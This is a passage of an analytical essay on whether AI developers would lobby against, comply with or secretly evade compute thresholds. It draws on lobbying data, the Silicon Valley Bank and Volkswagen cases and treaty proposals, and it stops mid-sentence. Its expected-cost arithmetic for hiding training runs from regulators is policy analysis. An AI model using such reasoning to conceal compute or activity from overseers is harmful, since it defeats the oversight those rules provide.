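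Larger technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most in Big Tech, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the second quarter, Google spent $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

At that rate OpenAI would spend $4.8 million in a year, so the $5 million in the example is roughly its entire federal lobbying budget. A campaign over one threshold would cost much less. OpenAI's lobbyists also worked on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and Meta's on child safety and energy. Companies report their total spending and a list of subjects, but they don't have to break down the spending by subject. If OpenAI spent a tenth of its budget on a compute threshold, *L* would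 be about $500,000, and lobbying would be worthwhile with a chance of success above 2.5%.

The same caution applies to the industry's total. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The current Congress has at least 99 AI-related bills, so only part of this money can have gone to lobbying on frontier models, and even less to lobbying on the compute threshold that defines them.

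Federal totals also exclude lobbying of state governments, which set all the American compute thresholds now in force. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and Governor Hochul had not yet acted on it.

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counted only organisations that declare at least €1 million, and found that the 23 biggest in technology spend €73 million in total. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Microsoft €7 million. These companies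 also lobby on privacy, online advertising, competition and data centres.

The European figures come from the companies themselves, and few officials check them. LobbyControl suspects that some companies declare too little, and it left out at least 16 organisations whose declared spending seemed implausibly high. The order of magnitude is enough for the example, though, because even Meta's whole European lobbying budget is far below the $50 million that the risk of detection adds to the cost of evading.

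These totals don't show how likely lobbying is to succeed. The record on compute thresholds suggests that *q* depends heavily on the request. Microsoft has not succeeded in getting the European threshold raised to 10^26. Attempts to block state AI laws, which TechCentral.ie describes as the industry's top legislative priority, have failed twice in Congress. Requests for lighter duties have been much more successful. Besides the concessions on audits and fines, opponents of SB 53 won an exclusion for some kinds of safety incident unless they cause actual harm, and an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

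The formula also covers such partial successes if *q* is the average share of the compliance cost that lobbying removes. A guaranteed 30% cut in a $20 million cost is worth $6 million, the same as a 30% chance of removing the rule. For a developer that is sure to cross the threshold, modestly reducing the duties may therefore be a better goal than raising the threshold.

### Super PACs and the Bores race

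Companies and investors can also try to change who writes the law. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center found that before the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to disclose their donors.

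Two rival networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

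Anthropic's support complicates a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First spent more than its rival on the most expensive race. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections.

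The expensive race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future said that it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the group's attacks would deter other legislators from trying to regulate the industry, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

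According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly (CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026)).

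Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but it's unclear whether its spending caused that defeat. Its opponents outspent it by almost two to one, and the primary had several other candidates. The result didn't help it much on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The RAISE Act stayed in force with the same compute threshold.

The spending would make more sense as a warning to other politicians. If so, it didn't stop Governor Pritzker, who signed the Illinois law about two weeks after Bores lost, or Governor Newsom, who proposed stricter rules in November. Some legislators may still have been deterred, and the effect could be larger than it looks because there is no record of bills that nobody introduced.

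The example also shows why election spending is hard to justify as a way to escape a single compute threshold. If a company spent $8.1 million to escape a compliance cost of $20 million, it would need a chance of success above 40% to break even. Defeating one candidate who has already passed his bill offers a far smaller chance than that. Donors presumably hope to influence many AI laws for years, which could be worth far more than $20 million to them.

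### Backlash

Leading the Future changed tactics after the primaries, spending about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge's analysis shortly before the vote found that only 5% of both networks' spending had gone to contested general election races. Voters had become angry about data centres and the threat to jobs. A poll described in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) found AI money less popular in some states than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group.

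The most expensive attempt to influence a competitive general election race also failed. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Super PACs can make their record look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that Leading the Future resembles. Fairshake counts 86 wins in 93 races, but its candidates won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A high success rate in elections is therefore a poor estimate of *q*, although money given to safe candidates may still buy goodwill.

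Backlash could easily make lobbying more expensive than complying. In the original example lobbying saves only $1 million. If it also brought a 5% chance that angry legislators would double the $20 million compliance cost, the expected extra cost would be

0.05 × 20 = 1

and the saving would disappear. The cost of evasion is so much higher that backlash would have to be very severe to change that comparison.

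Most of the evidence for backlash concerns election spending, and voters had reasons to dislike the AI industry whether or not it ran advertisements. Letters to a legislative committee seldom attract as much attention. In California such letters mostly led to concessions, though one complaint about SB 1047 led the committee to delete an exemption that developers could have used.

### Who pays when everyone benefits?

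A company that gets a threshold raised also frees its competitors from the rule, including those that spent nothing. Suppose ten developers each face a compliance cost of $20 million, and a $5 million campaign has a 20% chance of removing it. A company that pays for the whole campaign expects to spend

5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21

which is more than the cost of complying. If all ten split the bill, each expects to pay

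0.5 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.5

and the campaign is worthwhile. But each company would do better still by letting the other nine pay, so the campaign may never happen.

Trade associations help solve this problem by collecting fees from many companies. Groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote many of the letters on SB 1047 and SB 53. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 technology companies and their trade associations together spent $20 million on federal lobbying (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026).

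A large investor can also have enough at stake to pay for lobbying on its own. Andreessen Horowitz managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies when it opposed SB 1047, so it would have shared in whatever each of them gained from the bill's defeat. This may be one reason its founders were willing to give $50 million to Leading the Future when a single start-up would not.

Because rivals share the benefits of lobbying, a company can also prefer the existing rule, as Anthropic did with SB 53, if removing it would save less careful rivals more than it would save the company. Evasion, by contrast, benefits only the company that does it, giving it an advantage over competitors that comply. The formula omits this advantage, so it makes evasion look somewhat less attractive than it is.

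### The effect of time

Lobbying looks better over several years, because a successful campaign keeps paying off. Suppose the company has to pay the cost of compliance or concealment every year, and the yearly chance of detection stays at 5%. The lobbying campaign happens only once. Over five years, complying costs 100 and lobbying costs

5 + 0.7 × 100 = 75

so the company now needs only a 5% chance of success, compared with 25% when it looked one year ahead. The chance that the regulator discovers the evasion at some point in the five years is

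1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

and evasion costs roughly 50 + 0.23 × 1,001, or about 280. This is a little too high, since a company would stop paying for concealment once the regulator found out, but it would then have to start complying. An old violation also remains a danger after the company has stopped committing it. A former employee might report it years later, perhaps just before the company sells shares to the public.

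Changes in the law don't last forever either. President Trump revoked the first American compute threshold on his first day in office, and a later president could reverse his executive orders just as quickly. A national standard would need an act of Congress to survive future administrations, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* points out. Such an act is harder to obtain than an executive order but worth more to the companies that want it, so lobbying for one may justify the expense even at a lower *q*.

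### When complying is cheapest

Some compute thresholds create so little work that neither lobbying nor evasion is worth the effort. In SB 53's lighter tier, a developer's main task is to publish a basic report on each new frontier model. The developer can include the report in a system card, a document many developers already publish with new models, and can leave out trade secrets if it describes and justifies the omissions.

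If compliance costs $2 million, a $5 million lobbying campaign would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. Evasion would cost $10 million before counting any risk of detection. In general, a company gains nothing by evading a rule if evasion costs more than compliance, even when nobody enforces the rule.

SB 53 requires more of large developers, but it sets no particular safety standard for them to meet. Only work beyond what a company already does counts towards *C*, and according to Anthropic, leading developers were already doing most of what the bill required. Complying may cost such a company closer to $2 million than $20 million.

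This helps to explain why developers have argued far less about the 10^26 threshold than about audits, liability and government power to block a release. A report costs roughly the same whatever it contains, but an order to withhold a finished model could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. If *C* were $200 million and nothing else in the example changed, lobbying would cost $145 million, complying $200 million and evading still $60 million.

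## What do other industries show about lobbying and cheating?

Compute thresholds are too new to show how companies choose between lobbying and cheating over many years, but banks, multinational companies and car makers have a longer record. That record suggests that lobbying can cost very little compared with what companies gain from it. It gives much less support to the idea that a company with political influence has no reason to cheat.

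### The bank threshold that rose fivefold

The closest precedent is in American banking law. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to meet tougher requirements for capital and for assets they could sell quickly, undergo stress tests (simulations of a crisis), and plan for their own orderly failure.

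Critics attacked the $50 billion threshold much as Hooker later attacked 10^25. At a March 2015 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, complained that in five years nobody had properly explained where the number came from (*Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2016). The treasurer of Regions Bank spoke for a coalition of regional lenders, and banks including Fifth Third, M&T and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) submitted material. Oliver Ireland, a lawyer who had worked at the Federal Reserve for 26 years, cited a government study in which some banks above the threshold posed over 100 times as much risk to the financial system as others. He wanted regulators to consider a bank's complexity and its ties to other institutions as well as its size. Mark Olson, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, wanted to index such thresholds to the economy or the banking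 industry, because a fixed threshold covers more banks over time.

Senator Sherrod Brown replied that the stricter rules were never meant only for banks whose failure could bring down the whole financial system. A regional bank's collapse also hurts homeowners, small businesses and employees in its area, as happened in Ohio when Cleveland's National City Bank went under.

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked for a threshold of $250 billion when his bank was approaching $50 billion. According to Mother Jones (2023), he argued that SVB had a "low risk profile" and strong risk management, and that the extra checks would cost millions that it could otherwise lend to growing businesses. SVB spent over half a million dollars on lobbying between 2015 and 2018, according to documents obtained by the news site The Lever and described in The Post Millennial's *Silicon Valley Bank president pressured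 Congress to loosen restrictions on stress tests*.

Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in May 2018, when SVB had just passed $50 billion, as Fortune (2023) noted. SVB probably contributed little to the change, because much larger banks also wanted it and the president of the Atlanta Federal Reserve had publicly endorsed a higher threshold before the hearing.

The new law still allowed the Federal Reserve to apply the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but the Fed chose a lighter version. In July 2018 it raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, and in October 2019 it adopted a "tailoring" rule that sorted large banks into categories with different duties. The threshold that mattered to SVB was therefore $100 billion, and the duties above it were lighter than those the old law would have imposed.

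### What the reviews said after SVB failed

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, largely on deposits too big for federal insurance to cover in full. It invested most of this money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, which together made up about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

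In its review that spring, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers and directors first, and then its own supervisors for acting too slowly. But it also found that the change in thresholds had delayed closer supervision by at least three years. As SVB grew quickly, the Federal Reserve cut the hours it planned to spend examining the bank by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. The supervisory team had about eight people until 2021, when SVB moved into the higher class and the team grew to 20. Transition periods added to the delay, so although SVB passed $100 billion in June 2021, its first supervisory stress test would not have taken place until 2024.

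The staff also estimated that under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have had to count more of its losses on securities, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion. The old rules would more plausibly have helped by forcing SVB to change course months earlier, while it still had time, than by giving it enough liquid assets to survive the run. Making up a 17% shortfall would hardly have covered withdrawals of $140 billion in two days.

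The review cautions in a footnote that SVB might have managed its size to avoid the strictest of the old requirements, which applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Doing so would have been lawful, like a developer's decision to train with less compute.

Later reviews mostly gave the threshold less weight. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, concluded that the Federal Reserve's inspector general had not blamed tailoring for weaker supervision, except while SVB held between $50 billion and $100 billion. That exception is important because the new threshold released banks of that size from closer supervision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that supervisors had identified problems as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement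 action.

A new review by the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences attributes Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and to unclear responsibility for decisions, and not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced these initial findings in September 2026 (Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). So far the reviewers have mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, replied that the Federal Reserve's board had made the failure possible through its own decisions.

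Neither side is entirely neutral. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says the new inquiry was needed partly because the Fed's own staff had done the earlier one quickly and with a limited scope. But Bowman, who had called for the new inquiry, was on the board that adopted the tailoring rule. The reviews agree that supervisors knew about serious problems and failed to act in time. The higher threshold seems to have contributed to SVB's failure by leaving it with a small team during its fastest growth, but nobody can show that the bank would have survived without the change.

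The case suggests that even a large increase in an AI compute threshold may bring only a few years of relief. SVB outgrew the new threshold for closer supervision within three years, and training runs have grown much faster than banks. The case also shows the danger of giving fast-growing companies long transition periods. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because regulators can take a bank's size from its accounts but depend on developers for most figures on training compute. SVB's failure was also obvious within two days. If a higher compute threshold left a dangerous model unexamined, the link between the threshold and any resulting harm might never become clear.

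### Meta and the California social media bill

A California bill shows how lobbying can change a legal trigger that isn't a number. In 2024 Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. The bill won unanimous votes until Meta, Snap and technology trade groups began to lobby against it. The Senate Appropriations Committee then lowered the fines and raised the legal standard for imposing them, in amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

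Lowenthal said the amendments had "completely changed" the bill's purpose, and he shelved it. Meta had recommended a weaker law, and the result was no law that year. In the same session, Wiener accepted many amendments to SB 1047 and kept pursuing the bill, so the effect of such a concession depends partly on how much change the bill's author will accept.

Lowenthal thought his opponents had targeted the appropriations stage. The largest concessions to Anthropic on SB 1047 came at the same stage in the other chamber. Appropriations committees are supposed to consider what a bill would cost the state, but they can also rewrite it late in the session, after most of the public debate is over. A company that knows this may need only a small campaign.

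### A return of 22,000%

Taxes offer the best chance to measure what lobbying is worth, because companies report both what they spend on lobbying and what they pay in tax. American companies normally owed up to 35% on profits they brought home from abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them bring those profits home for one year at no more than 5.25%, so a company that moved $1 billion could save up to

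$1 billion × (0.35 − 0.0525) ≈ $298 million

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated companies' savings from their audited tax disclosures and compared them with what the companies had spent on lobbying for the provision. Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, which quotes a newspaper account of the study, gives the totals for 93 large multinationals. They saved more than $62 billion and had spent $283 million:

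$62 billion ÷ $283 million ≈ 220

That is $220 for every dollar. The drug company Eli Lilly alone reported spending $8.52 million in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the next dollar spent on lobbying would earn $220. Congress opened the tax break to any company with suitable foreign profits, whether or not it had lobbied. If Eli Lilly had spent nothing, the provision would probably have passed anyway and the company would have saved the same $2 billion. Lobbying may have earned the 93 companies a huge return as a group while each company's own spending made almost no difference.

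The study also looks at a campaign that succeeded, but a company deciding whether to start one needs to count the campaigns that fail. A campaign that returns $220 per dollar when it wins breaks even if it wins one time in 220. If it wins one time in 50, it returns about $4.40 per dollar on average, which is excellent but far below 22,000%. Mazza himself warned that nobody knows whether the return was typical, since it is usually impossible to measure what lobbying brings in.

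*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) is a broader study that doesn't rely on one law. It uses data on all American companies with public financial statements to compare each company's lobbying in one year with the share of its profits that it paid in tax the next year. It controls for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all companies in a given year. Among companies that lobby, spending 1% more on lobbying appeared to lower this effective tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

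That estimate can't hold for more than tiny changes in spending. If each extra 1% had this effect, a company that spent 30% more would cut its tax rate by about 13 points at the low end of the range and about 42 points at the high end, which is more than the entire 35% tax rate.

Estimates of the returns to lobbying can also be distorted by which companies choose to lobby. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reports that only about 10% of publicly traded companies lobby on their own behalf. Companies are more likely to lobby when they expect to win, so the returns of those that do will exaggerate what the others could get. Richter and colleagues argued that this should not distort their result because every company wants lower taxes. Their argument is only partly convincing, because companies that all want lower taxes can have very different chances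 of getting them. A company with a large factory in a powerful senator's state may receive a tax break for the sake of the jobs, and researchers who can't observe this will attribute the tax break to lobbying.

De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study that dealt with this problem better. It examined American universities, which lobby Congress for earmarks (grants that legislators direct to particular recipients). The researchers needed something that affected how much a university lobbied but had no direct effect on its earmarks. They used the overhead rates that universities negotiate with federal agencies, because the legislators who award earmarks don't set those rates. Lobbying brought in significantly more money when a university's representative sat on an appropriations committee. Otherwise, the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

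Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Congress for up to four years. They found that the two sides usually had similar resources, partly because each included a mix of companies, citizen groups and officials. Policies rarely changed, but when they did, the changes tended to be large. Compute thresholds have followed a similar pattern so far. The states have kept 10^26 through every round of amendments, while President Trump removed the federal threshold in a day.

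The tax figures are also a poor guide to how profitable lobbying over a compute threshold would be. To return 220 to 1, a $5 million campaign would have to save $1.1 billion. If compliance costs $20 million, the same campaign would return only 4 to 1 if it succeeded completely, and less after accounting for the chance of failure. Returns as high as those in the tax study are conceivable only when a rule could delay or block the sale of a major model.

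### When do companies change rules, and when do they get round them?

*Bribes, Lobbying and Development*, a 2011 paper by the economists Bård Harstad and Jakob Svensson, gives the best-known theory of how companies choose between bribing an official to ignore a rule and lobbying the government to change it. A new rule tends to last, but an official who takes a bribe can't credibly promise not to ask for another. The more the company invests, the more it has to lose, so the official can demand more.

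In Harstad and Svensson's model, companies bribe while a country is poor and switch to lobbying once they have grown enough, because bribes rise with a company's investment. For example, if bribes cost 5% of investment every year and changing the rule costs $3 million once, a company with $2 million invested would pay $1 million in bribes over ten years, while a company with $20 million invested would pay $10 million. Lobbying is cheaper for any company with more than $6 million invested. But fear of larger bribes discourages the investment that would make companies grow, so a country can get stuck at the bribery stage.

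In this model, tough penalties for corruption make companies more likely to lobby, but they also raise the bribes that officials demand, which reduces investment (The Journalist's Resource). If the government makes it cheap to break the rule, companies keep bribing even after they grow large enough that they would otherwise start lobbying. This second result applies fairly directly to AI laws with small fines.

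Campos and Giovannoni tested how lobbying relates to corruption in *Lobbying, Corruption and Political Influence* (2007), using survey answers from about 4,000 companies in 25 countries that were moving away from communism. They concluded that the two are substitutes "if anything", and the evidence warrants that caution. They also found that lobbying was a much more effective way to gain influence than corruption, even in the poorer countries. Their later work, *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes*, covered about 6,000 companies in 26 countries and focused on whom a company tries to influence. It distinguished lobbyists, who approach the people who make rules, from bribers, who approach the people who enforce them. They returned to this distinction in *Political institutions, lobbying and corruption*.

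Other research fits less well with the idea that lobbying and bribery are substitutes. Bennedsen, Feldmann and Lassen, in *Strong firms lobby, weak firms bribe*, found that larger and older companies have more political influence and pay bribes less often. Yet influence and bribery were uncorrelated at the level of the individual company. The chapter *Lobbyism or bribery* argues that lobbying is more common in poor countries than the usual account suggests. Macher, Mayo and Weymouth call the evidence for substitution limited, and note that most researchers have studied the two separately.

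Even strong evidence about bribery would only partly answer the question about covert evasion. An official who takes a bribe knows about the violation and agrees to ignore it, whereas a developer that hides a training run has to deceive the official. Honest regulators can nearly eliminate bribery but may still not know what a company is doing in its data centres. A country with little corruption could therefore have plenty of concealment that surveys about bribes would not detect.

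Harstad and Svensson's argument about rising costs has a counterpart among AI developers, though. A developer that conceals something has no corrupt official to pay, but its collateral loss grows with its value. Large developers should therefore prefer lobbying for much the same reason as large companies do in the model.

### Volkswagen had influence and cheated anyway

Volkswagen committed one of the largest regulatory frauds on record despite being very well connected politically. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of its voting shares, and the state's premier sits on its supervisory board. In 2013 the German government delayed stricter European limits on carbon dioxide from cars, which the country's car makers opposed.

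Volkswagen planned to sell diesel cars in the United States, where new limits on nitrogen oxides were much stricter than Europe's. It later admitted to American prosecutors that its employees had realised in 2006 they could not design a diesel engine that met those limits and would still attract enough buyers. They wrote software that detected laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

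Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it confessed in September 2015. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion, including buybacks, repairs and lawsuits. That is nearly three times its profit for 2014.

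The fraud can still have looked sensible to a manager who thought discovery was unlikely. Suppose that suitable equipment would have cost €300 per car, or €3.3 billion for 11 million cars. Compared with a loss of €30 billion, cheating is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below

3.3 ÷ 30 = 11%

and few people planning such a fraud in 2006 would have expected a university team to test their cars on the road. They may also have expected a much smaller penalty, since regulators had punished earlier emissions cheating far more lightly.

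Volkswagen's case refutes the claim that access to lawmakers prevents cheating, though one company can't show how common such cheating is. The case also makes it harder to estimate what an AI developer would lose besides the fine. Much of Volkswagen's loss came from penalties, compensation and the cost of dealing with the cars. Customers proved forgiving, and in 2016 the company sold more vehicles than any other car maker. AI customers might be equally forgiving, but a developer may be more exposed to its investors than Volkswagen was, because it depends on them to keep funding larger training runs. They could also sue if it had deceived them.

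The car industry also lobbied and cheated at the same time. In October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, EU governments agreed to introduce road tests but at first let new diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit in those tests. Car makers had lobbied for such an allowance. They could win concessions in Brussels even during the scandal, but Volkswagen's influence there and in Berlin had been of little use against an American limit. Similarly, an AI developer's influence in Washington is of little use against the European threshold.

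## When might a developer evade a threshold anyway?

A developer is most likely to evade a compute threshold when the rule stops it from training a model it badly wants and the developer can't persuade anyone with the power to change the rule. No compute threshold now in force forbids training, but several proposals would, including draft treaties that cap training worldwide. Some other conditions that weaken lobbying already exist, mainly for small and foreign developers.

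### Caps on training

The thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and the EU trigger duties such as publishing reports and testing models. A developer that accepts these duties may train a model of any size. The European Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market, but the AI Act gives it no power to stop the training.

Under a cap, complying would cost the company the value of the model it gave up. The table keeps the earlier assumptions: a $5 million campaign with a 30% chance of success, $10 million for concealment, a 5% chance of detection and a collateral loss of $1 billion. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

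| Cost of complying | Lobbying | Evading | Collateral loss at which evading costs as much as lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 60 | 179 |
| 200 | 145 | 60 | 2,699 |
| 2,000 | 1,405 | 60 | 27,899 |

A loss of $28 billion is less than 3% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, so fear of scandal might still deter the largest developers. On these assumptions, that fear could not deter a developer worth $10 billion, which doesn't have $28 billion to lose. A government that capped training would therefore need much better detection or much harsher penalties than California has.

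Among the American bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a cap, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), which mostly praises the bill, found that it gives officials no investigative powers, such as the power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections in their June draft, and the bill relies on severe penalties instead. A company under a suspension order would gain little from lobbying, because Congress could not amend the law before the order expired. It could still ask for a hearing, a form of voice that works within days.

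Other proposals would restrict training more broadly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested several ways the government could slow American developers. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about AI causing human extinction. One option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require each company to use perhaps 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes. That leaves 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Kumar and Manning, by comparison, assumed that 30% to 40% of AI computing goes into training released models.

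These proposals include stronger checks than current laws do. Lifland and colleagues want outside auditors to have extensive access inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with employee-like access. He says Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators would raise the chance of detecting evasion most where a developer's own staff are loyal or afraid to speak.

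### Limits set by treaty

No treaty limits training compute. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US government said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work, and an agreement on military decisions would not restrict training.

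Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency and its member countries would agree on limits that would be legally binding in each country. The agency could lower a limit to make up for better algorithms, whereas the FRONTIER Act's update clause only allows increases.

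*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 38 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much.

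A developer that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade more than one government. Scher and colleagues kept the number of governments small so that the parties could adjust the agreement quickly, and initially only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs it. If a developer had a 30% chance of persuading each government, and the two decided independently, it would have only a 9% chance of persuading both. The decisions would probably be linked, which could raise that chance if both governments wanted their companies to resume training, or lower it if each saw the other's request for a higher limit as a sign of cheating. The developer could also press its own government to leave the treaty, but that would mean ending an international agreement to change one number.

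A worldwide cap would also remove the option of leaving openly. A company can lawfully avoid one country's ban by training in another, unless the ban also covers training abroad. If nearly every country had joined the cap, the company would have to comply with it or evade it.

A government might also support cheating. A developer that evades a treaty with its own government's quiet approval has little to fear from prosecutors there, and may even gain political favour. Scher and colleagues took this danger seriously and built their proposed agreement around verification. Member countries would locate AI chips with the help of intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. Outside monitored facilities, they would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would work if governments adopted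 it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

An international agreement still seems distant. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use trade restrictions to get a mutual one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, whose company would have to comply, considers such a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

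### Developers with little influence

Small developers may have more reason to evade a threshold because they have less to lose from a scandal and less money for lobbying. The American laws mostly deal with this by giving them lighter duties. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk has no size test, so the incentive remains for a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP. But the start-up can lawfully argue to the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, or rely on a friendly government to lobby for it, as France has done for Mistral.

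Foreign companies can lobby too, and American ones are among the biggest lobbyists in Brussels. But being foreign is a much greater obstacle when relations between the two governments are hostile. A Chinese developer has almost no chance of getting Congress to relax a rule meant to hold China back, such as the export controls on advanced chips. Those controls limit hardware, not training runs, but they do restrict how much compute a Chinese developer can obtain. Since 2025 American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. These cases show that people evade controls on compute when the buyers can't hope to change the law, though they don't show how an AI developer would treat a threshold, because the accused were mostly traders.

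A domestic company can also lose its influence, as Anthropic did with the Trump administration. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its models. Anthropic went further and withdrew the models from everyone to avoid any risk of breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. LawAI objected that the government had used powers never designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. Although Anthropic had good grounds for complaint, it complied and kept lobbying Congress for a statute. But it could hardly have disobeyed in secret, because cutting off millions of users is public and easy for officials to check.

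### Runs that can't wait

Changing a threshold can take longer than training a model. A large enough cluster can finish a run of 10^26 operations in under two weeks, while France's request for a new European threshold had changed nothing after almost two years. But no current law makes a developer wait for permission to train. It can start training, accept the duties and lobby at the same time, so slow legislatures give it no reason to hide the run.

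A compulsory delay would give it one. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, while Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. For a rough sense of the stakes, suppose a release would raise a company's revenue by $2 billion a year. Holding it back for 90 days would cost

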